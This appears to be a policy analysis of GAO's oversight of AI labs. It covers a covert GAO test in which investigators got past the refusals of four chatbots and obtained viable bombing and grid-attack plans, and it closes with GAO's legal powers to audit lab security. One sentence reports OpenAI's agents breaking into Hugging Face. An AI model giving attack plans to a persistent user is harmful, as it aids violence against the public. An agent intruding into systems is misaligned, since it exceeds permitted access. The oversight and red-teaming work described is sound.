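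So the reputation of GAO's head matters more for a public version than for an ordinary audit, where readers can check more of the evidence. It also matters more when the findings are favorable. If Ueland's GAO criticized security at a Trump agency, Democrats would probably believe it, because he would have had little reason to invent the problem. If it reported that the agency was well protected and withheld the details, many Democrats would suspect a favor. Under a head whom Republicans regarded as a Democrat, many Republicans would have the same suspicion about a favorable report on a Democratic administration's agency.

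Losing staff would be more serious for GAO than losing its reputation. Anderson writes that former GAO officials have warned that a politicized GAO could drive out experienced employees. Specialists who can test a network have plenty of other potential employers, and without enough of these specialists even a neutral GAO would miss flaws.

Congress could rely less on one person's reputation by having cleared staff from both parties compare the restricted and public versions of an audit and advise whether the public one gives a fair impression. If it does, a statement saying so from a committee's senior Republican and senior Democrat would probably reassure people more than any promise Ueland or another nominee could make at a hearing.

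## What has GAO already tested at AI companies?

GAO has examined AI companies mainly by interviewing them about their practices, which it has done since 2023, and by covertly testing their products. In spring 2026 its investigators posed as ordinary users of four popular chatbots and got all four to produce information that could help someone plan an attack. Neither the interviews nor the covert test checked how well the companies protect their own computers.

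### How the covert test began

GAO ran the covert test at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, whose party was then in the minority. She asked GAO to describe how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that would worsen threats to national security and the economy, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026 and produced a 61-page report, according to Mascaro's Associated Press article, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

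The report, GAO-27-108814, is dated October 16, 2026, but GAO released it on November 18, 33 days later. A requester can hold back a finished report for up to 30 days. Hassan probably did so, since the delay was close to that limit and she held a conference call with reporters about the findings.

GAO chose the four most popular platforms based on usage statistics from April 2026: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. After talking to experts, it settled on two attack scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It then randomly assigned each platform a letter from A to D and one of the scenarios, with two platforms per scenario, according to the AI news site Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

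The random draw kept GAO from giving a particular company the easier task, even unconsciously, but it did not make the two tasks equally hard.

The investigators tested each platform once, without telling the companies. They needed no special access, because anyone can open an account. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a blog post by a businessman who writes about chatbot failures, gives some further details of the setup. The investigators posed as people who knew little about AI. They started on free versions and later subscribed to Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits. GAO's rule was to end a test once the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it.

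### What GAO found, and how it checked

All four platforms produced information that GAO judged feasible, each in under 12 hours. The prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusing the request, removing information or suspending the account, and the investigators got around them. GAO cautions in the report's web summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The investigators could pretend to know little about AI, but they were professionals, and a real novice might have taken longer or given up.

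GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. One expert commanded a bomb squad at a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Another worked on keeping operations running at an association of electric companies, Brinsa reports. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of information technology and cybersecurity audits, said the experts confirmed that both kinds of attack would have had an effect.

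The investigators also visited sites and found mistakes in the platforms' output, including roads in the wrong place. They could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints. GAO called information viable if someone could probably carry out a plan based on it, which is a lower standard than showing that the attack would succeed.

GAO sometimes uses stronger wording than this. At the top of its web page, GAO writes that its prompts "produced verified, feasible attacks". Further down, it describes "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor", which fits the evidence better. GAO also concluded that malicious actors with these plans could have caused "grave harm". That may be true, but it depends on steps GAO did not check and on things no chatbot controls, such as whether the police notice.

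The information was not new. GAO was concerned that the platforms could combine it into a plan within hours, when this would otherwise take weeks or months. But all four tests used a chatbot, and GAO did not run one in which similar investigators had only a search engine. The tests therefore measured how long the work took with AI but not how much time AI saved. If a determined person could find the same material in a few days without a chatbot, the added risk is smaller than the headlines suggested.

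### Three bad answers out of 325

Walsh told FedScoop that one of the companies had reviewed more than 300 prompts from GAO. By the company's count, about a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals, and the rest steered the user toward something less harmful. Walsh said this was "almost showing off their safeguards," but GAO still got the information it was after.

OpenAI made a similar argument in its letter to GAO. According to Brinsa, the company had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, or less than 1 percent, fell short of its current policies. Walsh may have been referring to OpenAI, but he did not name the company.

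OpenAI's count and GAO's conclusion can both be right, because OpenAI graded each answer separately and GAO judged what the investigators had at the end. Three bad answers may be enough for a plan, and so may many answers that each look harmless. Against someone patient enough to send 300 messages, the result of the whole conversation matters more than the share of good answers, and GAO succeeded in all four conversations.

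The share of acceptable answers can still help OpenAI's engineers see which replies to fix, and it suggests that the safeguards made GAO's result harder to get. But the share depends on which answers OpenAI judged acceptable, and readers cannot check those judgments without seeing the conversations.

### What GAO left out of the report

GAO withheld the prompts, the specific "recipes" for the attacks, and which platform got which scenario. Walsh said it did so for safety. The results appear under the letters A to D. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request.

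In one respect this is more open than the 2018 weapons report, in which GAO named no weapons. Here GAO named all four products and said that every one had produced usable information, so the letters hide little of the main result. If two platforms had resisted for 24 hours and two had not, readers would have known that half of the most popular chatbots failed the test without knowing which ones. GAO would then have had to choose between protecting the details and warning the public about particular products.

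GAO also seems to have used its own judgment about what to remove, which the Yellow Book allows when someone could misuse the details. In an audit of a federal agency, the agency marks the sensitive passages. Here GAO wrote the prompts and commercial products generated the answers, so no audited agency was entitled to mark the draft. An AI company could dispute the findings in its letter, but it could not, as an agency can, block publication of a finding by calling it sensitive.

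GAO-27-108814 is an ordinary public report, with no C or SU in its number. If GAO also gave Congress a restricted companion report containing the prompts, cleared staff could check whether the public text is fair. Without one, the companies would be in the best position outside GAO to check it.

A chat leaves a written record on both sides, so a dispute like the one over GAO's 2010 college tests should be easier to settle. However, two companies deleted parts of the investigators' chat histories the day after testing, and GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or an error was responsible, according to Brinsa.

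### How the companies replied

GAO printed responses from all four companies. The companies generally pointed to their existing policies and noted that models make mistakes or that no technology can stop every harmful use. All four also said their products had improved since the test.

According to Mascaro, Anthropic accepted that a persistent user who lies about the reason for a request can get harmful material from an AI model, and wrote, "we take the finding seriously". It said it assumes any single protection can fail, so it uses several layers. But it also said it could not verify GAO's findings, and objected to the comparison between models.

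The objection to comparing models is a good one, because GAO tested each platform only once, on one of two quite different tasks. Even two platforms given the same task were tested in separate conversations, which may have gone differently for reasons unrelated to the product. If Platform A disclosed its information sooner than Platform C, that would not show that A's safeguards were weaker. However, GAO's main finding does not depend on any ranking, and would stand even if GAO had tested and reported on only one of the four platforms.

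Anthropic's complaint that it could not verify the findings is also reasonable, because a company that cannot find the conversation will struggle to identify which safeguard failed. At least one company had enough detail to sort its answers into categories. If Anthropic had less, GAO could still give it more detail privately, without risk to the public.

The argument about layers is harder to judge because GAO stopped once it had the information. A real attacker would still have had to act on it, and the company might have noticed in the meantime. One company suspended the investigators' account after testing ended, but they already had the information by then, so the suspension could only have prevented later misuse. The test was not designed to show whether a company would also have alerted the police.

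Google said GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond to the findings and acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI said it works to improve safety with each release.

About half a year passed between the test and its publication, and AI companies update their products often, so their claims of improvement are plausible. GAO asks federal agencies for evidence of their fixes, and it could check the companies' unverified claims fairly cheaply by repeating the four tests on the current models. If the tests no longer succeeded, that would not prove the products were safe, but it would be better evidence than the companies' four letters.

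### What a single test can prove

GAO acknowledged that it tested each platform once and that its sample was not statistically significant, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), an automated comparison of the press coverage. Walsh also referred to "our single test of each of these companies".

One success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but it gives very little information about how often. If GAO's test on one platform were repeated many times, the success rate could be anywhere from 2.5 to 100 percent, based on a 95 percent confidence interval for one success in one attempt. Pooling all four tests raises the lower end to about 40 percent, but that treats four different products and two different tasks as if they were the same.

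Failing to get past a platform's safeguards in 24 working hours would have shown even less, because a more skilled or more patient person might still have succeeded with more time or a different approach. A test like this can therefore reveal a weak safeguard much more easily than it can show that a safeguard is strong.

GAO also tested only the most used products. That makes sense if the worry is what an ordinary person could do with a familiar app, but Congress cannot use the finding to judge less popular models, which may have better or worse safeguards.

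Within those limits, the evidence gives good support to Walsh's modest conclusion that the products are "not fully in the control" of the companies running them. The companies wanted their chatbots to refuse such requests, but all four chatbots eventually produced the information.

### What developers have told GAO voluntarily

GAO's other work on AI companies relies on their cooperation. For *Generative AI Technologies and Their Commercial Applications* (June 2024), the first in a series of reports on generative AI, GAO reviewed the literature and interviewed several leading developers.

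The second report, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-25-107651), from October 2024, is the most useful for judging what cooperation can achieve. Senators Gary Peters and Edward Markey asked for it. GAO interviewed eight developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. All eight had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 about managing AI risks. GAO also read the documents that developers publish about their models.

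The companies described how they test their models before release, monitor them afterwards, and hire experts to attack them in search of flaws, a practice called red teaming. GAO reported these practices as what the developers "state" that they do, and added that "we did not evaluate the efficacy of these practices".

GAO could not have tested what the companies said about their training data. The developers gave only general descriptions, such as saying that the data came from public websites, and regarded the rest as proprietary. GAO wrote that without details of how they select the data, it could not evaluate whether their processes work. It sent its draft to outside experts, who could catch technical errors but would not necessarily know whether a company had described its own practices accurately.

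The report also covers how developers protect sensitive data, which is the closest it comes to addressing an AI lab's security. One unnamed developer told GAO that it uses "advanced security measures" to keep interactions with data secure and isolated, but GAO did not explain what the measures were. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, by contrast, GAO examined the systems themselves and found 94 technical flaws that an interview might not have revealed.

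Proprietary information came up again in GAO's April 2025 report on the environmental and human effects of generative AI. GAO suggested that developers could publish more about their models and their use of energy and water, but noted that they may not want to release information they view as proprietary.

These interviews are still useful because a company's admissions can help auditors decide where to look, even if its assurances need checking. In the October 2024 report, developers acknowledged that their models might be open to attack, and experts told GAO that getting around the safeguards took no advanced technical skill. GAO's investigators confirmed the first point in 2026 and found some support for the second.

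GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), another assessment, published in November 2026, drew on interviews with industry, agencies and academics, and on a meeting of experts held over several days. It covers how attackers and defenders use AI, not how AI companies defend themselves. It reported that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in cyberattack or defense. An auditor needs such criteria because without them a company can object that the standard was arbitrary. In the covert test, GAO had to supply its own definition of "viable".

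### Misuse of a chatbot and theft of a model

The covert test was about misuse. GAO's investigators sent text to the company's servers and got text back, as a chatbot customer does. They could learn what the model would produce for them, but they couldn't see the computers it runs on.

Theft is a different danger because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run the model on other machines. The company could not suspend the thief's account or monitor the conversations, and the thief could try to remove any safeguards that remained. A foreign government might therefore prefer stealing the weights to trying to persuade the company's chatbot to help it.

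GAO's four tests don't show how hard that would be, because a chatbot can be easy or hard to misuse regardless of how well the company guards its weights. For example, a company could block every harmful prompt and still let too many employees copy the weights. To judge how well the weights are guarded, auditors would have to see who can reach them, how the company has set up its network, and whether its staff would notice an intruder. GAO gathers this kind of evidence at federal agencies, but it could not get it from a $20 subscription. Trying to break into a company's network undercover would go far beyond opening an account, and GAO would need the company's consent or new authority from Congress to do it.

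## Could Congress give GAO the power to inspect AI labs?

Congress could probably give GAO this power by passing a law. In the 1970s it let GAO enter energy companies' premises, copy their records and question witnesses under oath, and that law has not been repealed. Without a similar law for AI, GAO can examine a lab's security only if the lab agrees or, to a limited extent, if a federal contract gives GAO access to particular records.

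### Ordering an audit is the easy part

A committee could ask GAO for a report on how well AI labs protect their model weights, or Congress could require one by law. But either would bind only GAO, so the labs would not have to cooperate. If they shared nothing beyond their published policies, GAO would have to rely on those policies and on what the labs said in interviews, much as it did in October 2024.

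GAO's general powers cover federal money and programs, not a private company's security. Section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code gives it a right to see records, mainly those of federal agencies.

Section 716 lets the Comptroller General subpoena records from people outside the government and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. But this works only for records that GAO already has a right to see "by law or by agreement" of the person who holds them. GAO therefore can't subpoena a lab's records unless the lab has agreed to provide them or another law gives GAO access. The subpoena power also covers only records, so GAO can't use it to question engineers, walk through a data center or test a network.

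A congressional committee could subpoena a lab and ask GAO to help analyze the resulting documents and testimony. This would be quicker than passing a law, but it would not provide access to the lab's systems.

### Asking the labs for permission

A lab might agree to a GAO inspection to reassure its customers or to avoid a stricter law. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory third-party reviews of AI companies' technology. Those reviews would assess the technology's safety, so the endorsement doesn't commit OpenAI to letting government auditors into its network.

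The words "by agreement" could make a voluntary audit easier to enforce. If a lab signed an agreement to open certain records and then changed its mind, GAO could apparently subpoena them under section 716. That gives GAO a strong reason to seek a signed agreement rather than informal cooperation, but it also gives the lab's lawyers a good reason to keep the list of records short.

GAO tried a voluntary study of another secretive industry, pharmaceuticals, in the 1970s, and it ended in court. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Merck & Co., Inc* (1983) describes the study in a footnote. Senator Gaylord Nelson wanted GAO to look into drug companies' costs, and in 1973 GAO proposed a two-phase study. Merck and five other companies agreed to the first phase, which collected background data. The second phase would have covered more sensitive matters, and Merck wanted assurances that its cost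 data would stay confidential.

GAO initially agreed to keep data on individual companies and drugs confidential and anonymous. But Nelson, Senator Edward Kennedy and their staffs insisted that only publication would serve their purpose. GAO then formally demanded records from all six companies, and five fought the demands in court.

An AI lab would have the same reason to worry. It would negotiate with GAO, but GAO works for members of Congress who may want names and numbers. GAO's promise of confidentiality would be more convincing if the congressional requester accepted it in writing before the audit began.

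Even a well-run voluntary audit would have a selection problem, because the labs with the worst security have the most reason to refuse. Congress could not use a good report on three willing labs to judge the security of a fourth that refused.

### Auditing the agencies that assess AI models

GAO has a much clearer right to examine what federal agencies do with the labs. The main civilian agency working with them is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had all agreed to let CAISI evaluate models before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on models whose safeguards the developers had deliberately reduced.

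GAO could ask for CAISI's test results, its letters to the labs and its agreements with them. A nondisclosure agreement between CAISI and a lab would probably not stop GAO from suing for the records, because section 716 makes exceptions for records protected by statute, not those protected only by contract.

But CAISI mainly evaluates what models can do. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes CAISI's focus as risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A test of whether a model can write malware does not show whether an employee could steal the model's weights, so GAO could read all of CAISI's files and still know little about the labs' own security.

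Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) has also had a role. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary program for models with advanced hacking abilities. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, a lab can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Agencies then evaluate the model against a classified benchmark. The order does not require a license or permit to release a model.

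The order also requires protections for the models that labs submit, including cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. GAO could audit those protections today. If government evaluators hold copies of unreleased models, a thief might find the government an easier target than the lab, so this is probably the most useful audit of model weight security that GAO could do without a new law or a lab's permission.

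The NSA's part would be harder to audit. Its director decides which models the program covers, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the process to run as a classified intelligence function. GAO cannot sue for records that the president designates as foreign intelligence, or subpoena them from private companies. Testing an American company's chatbot is not obviously foreign intelligence, but section 716 leaves the designation to the president. If the president designated the testing records this way, GAO would have to rely on persuasion to get them, even the lab's own copies.

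In August, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Kirsten Gillibrand, asked the administration which agencies would judge models under the program and whether independent experts would take part, Campus Technology reports. They wanted an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. GAO could ask the same questions and would have a legal right to at least some of the supporting documents.

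### Records that come with a contract

GAO has a right to examine some records of companies that sell to the government. The defense contracting law, as published by GovInfo, requires contracts awarded by methods other than sealed bids to let GAO examine records that "directly pertain to" the contract and involve transactions relating to it. GAO may also interview current employees about those transactions. The U.S. Code has a matching rule for civilian contracts.

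The Supreme Court's Merck decision shows how much the word "directly" matters. Merck had four fixed-price contracts to supply drugs, three with a defense agency and one with the Veterans Administration. GAO wanted Merck's cost records to judge whether the prices were reasonable. The Court let GAO see records of direct costs, such as materials, labor and manufacturing overhead. GAO could not see records of research and development, marketing, distribution and administration costs, except where Merck had included them in its direct costs.

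The Court relied partly on the law's history. In 1951, Representative Clare Hoffman added the word "directly" to limit what he called "snooping" in private business. The justices weighed the public's interest in an honest price against the company's interest in keeping officials out of its affairs, and found that opening records of indirect costs to GAO would intrude too far.

If the Pentagon buys a chatbot that the lab also sells to everyone else, records about the servers that handle the Pentagon's data would probably pertain directly to the contract. Records about the network where the lab trains its next model seem more like Merck's research and development records, though that network is the part a foreign government would most want to get into. GAO could argue that the Pentagon depends on the same weights, so their protection is directly relevant to the contract. That argument would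 be stronger if the contract itself set rules for guarding them. But GAO might have to wait for a court to agree. It sent Merck its demand in August 1974 and got the final ruling in April 1983.

One part of the ruling helps GAO. Merck argued that GAO was really studying the industry to satisfy a few members of Congress. The Court held that this purpose did not take away GAO's right to records directly pertinent to the contracts. A lab therefore could not defeat a valid contract-based request merely by showing that a senator had prompted it.

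The contract clause has other limits. It doesn't cover interviews with former employees, and a company doesn't have to create records it doesn't ordinarily keep. The clause also doesn't give GAO the right to inspect a company's plant, which the Pentagon has under some contracts, such as those that reimburse the company's costs. GAO's access ends three years after the final payment.

Labs have also worked for the Pentagon under prototype agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. In mid-2025, the Pentagon's AI office announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. At least the OpenAI and Anthropic deals were prototype agreements.

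The law on such agreements, in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, looks more generous to GAO at first. An agreement worth more than $5 million must let GAO examine the records of any party, and the clause does not include the "directly pertain" limit. But there are several ways around it:

- The clause does not apply to a company that had no other agreement giving any government body audit access in the year before.
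- If a company's only government deals in that year were cooperative agreements or other transactions of this kind, GAO can see only the types of records that those deals opened.
- The Pentagon official in charge of the contracting office can waive the clause in the public interest, after telling Congress and GAO why.

A young lab new to defense work could easily have qualified for the first exception in 2025, but Google probably could not, because it has long sold to the government. GAO's rights at each lab therefore depend on the wording of the lab's agreement and on what the lab had sold before. GAO should at least know about any waivers.

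Access through contracts also depends on the lab keeping the government as a customer. SecureWorld reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after a dispute over limits on autonomous weapons. If a lab lost all its federal business, GAO would lose its contract rights within three years of the last payment, even though the lab's model weights would be just as attractive to thieves.

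Congress could fix some of this by requiring any lab that sells AI to the government to accept a GAO security audit. Merck did not dispute that Congress could similarly make contractors disclose all their cost records as a condition of doing business with the government. The audit requirement would be simpler than regulating the whole industry, but a lab could avoid it by giving up its government sales.

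### The power Congress gave GAO over energy companies

After the 1973 oil embargo, Congress did not trust the energy industry's own figures, and it twice gave GAO access to private companies' records. The two laws differ in ways that matter for AI.

The first, from 1974, is in the U.S. Code's *Comptroller General, powers and duties*. It required GAO to monitor the new Federal Energy Administration and let GAO request records and written information from anyone who ran a business involved in energy supply or major energy use, whether or not the business had a government contract.

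Under this law, GAO could subpoena a company only after a committee with jurisdiction passed a resolution naming the company and setting out what GAO needed and why. A company that ignored the subpoena risked a court order and punishment for contempt. GAO's reports were available to the public, but GAO had to keep trade secrets out of them. It could still share those secrets confidentially with committees, courts and other agencies.

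The 1975 law went further. The U.S. Code's *Verification examinations* let GAO check the accuracy, reliability and adequacy of information from three groups:

- companies that had to report energy information to the government
- energy producers, refiners, pipeline operators and wholesale distributors whose information a federal agency had used, even if they had supplied it voluntarily
- large oil companies that produced, refined and sold petroleum, whose financial information GAO could examine

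GAO had to do an examination if a committee responsible for energy asked for one. Under the U.S. Code's *Powers and duties of Comptroller General* (2021), GAO could subpoena witnesses and documents, demand written answers under oath, and enter any business premises at a reasonable time after showing credentials and giving written notice. Once inside, its staff could inspect the facility, copy records, and count and sample fuel stocks, so they could verify for themselves how much fuel a company held.

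These powers are still in the U.S. Code, but that doesn't show that GAO used them often or ever overcame a company's refusal to comply. Until Congress dropped the requirement in 1996, GAO had to report to Congress each year on how it used the powers and what deficiencies it found. Those reports are worth reading before drafting an AI law, because a power that GAO hardly used would be a much weaker precedent.

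The 1975 law is a relevant precedent for AI labs because it covered information that companies gave the government voluntarily. Labs now voluntarily give information to CAISI and may soon give it to the NSA program. A similar law could let GAO verify what a lab had told an agency about how it protects its models.

But a direct copy would have two weaknesses. A lab with poor security would pass GAO's examination if it had described that security accurately, and labs could avoid scrutiny by telling the government less. Congress would need to require labs to report on their security and authorize GAO to judge the security as well as the report.

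In 2020, Congress also gave GAO access to private businesses that received federal pandemic aid. The pandemic relief law, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code's *General Duties and Powers* (2023), lets GAO see their records, interview them, and inspect the facilities where they did related work. GAO can enforce these rights through section 716. This law is a cleaner model for a modern bill than the 1975 law, but it applies to companies that took public money, so the energy laws are a better precedent for inspecting a company that took none.

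### When someone refuses

A legal right of access is of little use if GAO can't enforce it. After the ranking Democrats on two House committees asked GAO to investigate Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, Cheney refused to hand over its records, including whom it had met. GAO's head, David Walker, sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case, *Walker v. Cheney*, in 2002, and GAO did not appeal. The judge ruled that Walker lacked standing because he had suffered no personal injury and because no chamber or committee of Congress had subpoenaed the records or authorized the lawsuit.

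After a long delay, Congress responded with the GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017, which the Senate passed 99–0. Under the act, GAO may sue for agency records, and courts must treat that permission as in force until Congress repeals it. This seems aimed at the judge's point that Congress had not backed Walker's suit. It may not be enough, because standing is a constitutional requirement that Congress can't simply waive.

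GAO had trouble getting records for *DOGE* (2026), an audit of ordinary computer security. The auditors tried for 18 months to find out what the Department of Government Efficiency's teams could access in six agencies' computer systems. Four agencies reported that the teams had access to more than 23 systems, some with sensitive personal information, but did not provide enough information to show what team members could do in them. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) did not answer the question about access. Those two agencies and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) did not answer questions about security controls.

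The VA's silence is striking because it worked with GAO on the audit of veterans' health data at about the same time. An agency may cooperate with one security audit and ignore another that is politically awkward.

Three of the agencies cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding it, according to *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026). GAO replied that it had routinely obtained such information in earlier cybersecurity audits and kept it confidential. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which provided some documents, complained that GAO was unduly burdening its work.

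DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, reports that two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate. NOAA's general counsel doubted that GAO could audit an agency at the request of a committee's ranking member. This objection has some basis but looks weak. The law on evaluating federal programs refers to requests from a committee, not from one of its members, but it also lets the Comptroller General start an evaluation without any request, and GAO's right to agency records does not depend on who asked. Congress could avoid the objection by ordering an AI audit in a statute.

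GAO was not always refused. In April 2026, it reported that a DOGE team had had broad access to three Treasury payment systems and that one team member had failed to secure information properly. But in another DOGE review, GAO reported that the White House, Elon Musk and government agencies had not fully cooperated, according to NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*.

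An AI lab would find it harder than the White House did to resist a valid subpoena, because it can't claim to be a separate branch of government and federal courts regularly enforce subpoenas against companies. But in the Merck case, the United States joined the lawsuit on GAO's side. GAO can't count on that support now, since an administration that won't give GAO its own records may not help it get a company's.

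### What is before Congress

Two House bills from 2026 would require audits of the leading AI labs. The Great American AI Act, released in June, would have OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind audited twice a year and would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. In July, a bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is drawn from the June bill and proposes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

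In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he also wanted to add rules on containing AI models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

The press accounts of these bills don't describe any power for GAO to inspect labs, but the full text could still include one, as could the annual defense and intelligence bills. Congress often uses the defense bill to give GAO work that gets little attention. In the fiscal 2013 defense law, for example, it told GAO to review how Pentagon auditors documented their requests for contractors' internal audit reports. A short provision on lab security could easily be added the same way.

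A new law would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and Trump might not sign because the White House budget office is hostile to GAO. The most realistic way to pass the provision may be to attach it to a defense bill that he wants to sign.

### What a law would need to include

A law on these lines would need to settle at least the following:

- **Who is covered.** The definition should not depend on federal contracts, and it should include cloud companies that store a lab's weights.
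- **Who can order an audit.** A fixed schedule, or a duty to act when a committee asks, would prevent disputes like the one with NOAA.
- **What GAO can examine.** It would need records, systems, facilities, and current and former employees. The energy law let GAO sample fuel, but an AI law should state expressly that GAO may test security controls.
- **How GAO gets in.** The law should require notice and credentials, and provide for a court order if the lab refuses.
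- **How GAO enforces its rights.** A right of access "by law" would bring section 716's subpoenas into play, but GAO would need separate power to compel testimony. A committee resolution before each lawsuit might help with standing.
- **What happens with intelligence work.** Otherwise a president could put a lab's records out of reach by designating its work with the NSA as intelligence.
- **How GAO protects the records.** GAO's duty to match the supplying agency's confidentiality would not help a lab, whose records come from no agency, so the law would need its own rule, with penalties.
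- **Who decides what the public can't read.** No agency would automatically have the right to mark the draft.
- **Who pays.** GAO expects to have fewer staff in fiscal 2027, and specialists who can test an AI lab's security are expensive.

Congress could leave out some of these and still get a useful audit. But without access to the lab's systems, GAO would mostly be reading what the lab had written about its own security.

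### Objections to letting GAO in

Congress could probably let GAO inspect AI labs, report what it finds and make recommendations, but a law that also let GAO fine a lab or stop it from releasing a model might well be struck down. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court distinguished between gathering information, which Congress can assign to its own officers, and enforcing the law, which it can't. Some lawyers would still argue that inspecting private companies is a job for the executive branch. This objection is serious because the Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* that the Comptroller General can't exercise executive power.

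It is less clear whether GAO could sue to enforce a subpoena, because the Court in *Buckley* also treated suing to enforce the law as an executive function. A lab could argue that this rules out a GAO suit, and GAO could answer that it was only trying to get information for Congress. In case a court sided with the lab, the law could also let the Justice Department or the lawyers of either chamber bring the case. The law should also explain what legislation the audits would inform, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress has no general power to expose private affairs.

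The right to enter a building raises a separate problem. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that federal workplace safety inspectors generally needed a warrant to enter a business without the owner's consent. It made an exception for a few industries with a long history of close regulation, such as alcohol and firearms. AI does not obviously qualify for that exception. Congress passed the energy law three years before this decision, so GAO may not be able to enter a refinery today without consent or a warrant, even though the law is still in the Code. A warrant requirement would make little difference to most audits, which need weeks of cooperation rather than a surprise visit.

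Labs would also reasonably worry about trade secrets, since GAO's working papers could reveal the weak points of several labs at once. The 1975 law barred GAO from disclosing geological information that could seriously harm a company, except to a committee of Congress. But the penalties for breaking that rule refer to a section that is no longer in the Code, so they may not work. The AI law would therefore need its own penalties.

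Tax law offers a better model for controlling who sees the records. At least once every six months, the Comptroller General must designate by name the GAO staff who may see information that identifies a taxpayer, and send the list to several committees. GAO could do the same for lab records. Congress could also forbid GAO to copy model weights, since GAO could check how well a lab guards them without having copies.

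The harder problem is protecting the records after GAO gives them to Congress. Under the 1975 law, information that GAO gathered for a committee became the committee's property, and the committee's rules governed its release. A lab familiar with the drug study would want stronger protection. Congress could limit the most sensitive details to members and staff with clearances, but it is unlikely to promise never to publish anything.

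Finally, GAO might become a regulator without meaning to. If no law sets a security standard for labs, GAO would have to choose one, and a bad report could drive away a lab's customers even though GAO can't order changes. Congress, or an agency it appoints, could prevent this by setting the standard first. GAO would then report whether labs met it, and somebody else would decide what to do about those that didn't.

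Congress has been cautious about letting GAO inspect banks. GAO needs a regulator's written consent to examine an open insured bank on site, but it can see samples of the regulators' examination reports and the working papers behind them. If Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act, it could similarly have GAO check the work of the labs' auditors and visit a lab only when that work looked unreliable. This would require fewer specialists and raise fewer constitutional problems than inspecting every lab directly, but Congress would first have to create audits worth checking.

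## What would an AI lab audit test, and what could it publish?

If GAO had access to a lab, it could test whether attackers of a stated strength could copy the lab's model weights, then publish a grade without describing any flaw. This would be harder than auditing a federal agency because no binding standard specifies how well a lab must guard its weights, and because there are so few leading labs that readers could often work out which one an anonymous finding describes. GAO faced both problems in 2008, when it reviewed security at the country's five highest-containment biology labs.

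### The question

An auditor's question is more useful if it specifies the asset, the attacker and the outcome. For example, could a criminal group, or an employee acting alone, copy the weights of the lab's most capable model? Asking only "Is this lab secure?" isn't useful, because no lab can keep out every possible attacker.

GAO would also have to decide which models an audit covers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), an industry draft, lets each organization set the capability threshold above which a model needs the strictest protection. A lab could shrink an audit by setting a high threshold, so GAO or Congress should set it instead.

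A lab's secrets include its training methods as well as its model weights. A rival that learned those methods might build a similar model without stealing anything from a server. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that such knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of it. Weights are easier to audit because they are very large files that a lab can keep in a few places. GAO could reasonably start with weights, as long as it told readers that a good grade did not cover training methods or sabotage.

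### The criteria

The best-known yardstick comes from RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts and set out five security levels for model weights. Each level is defined by the attackers a lab should be able to stop and includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Testing RAND expects | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Internal reviews | Not specified |
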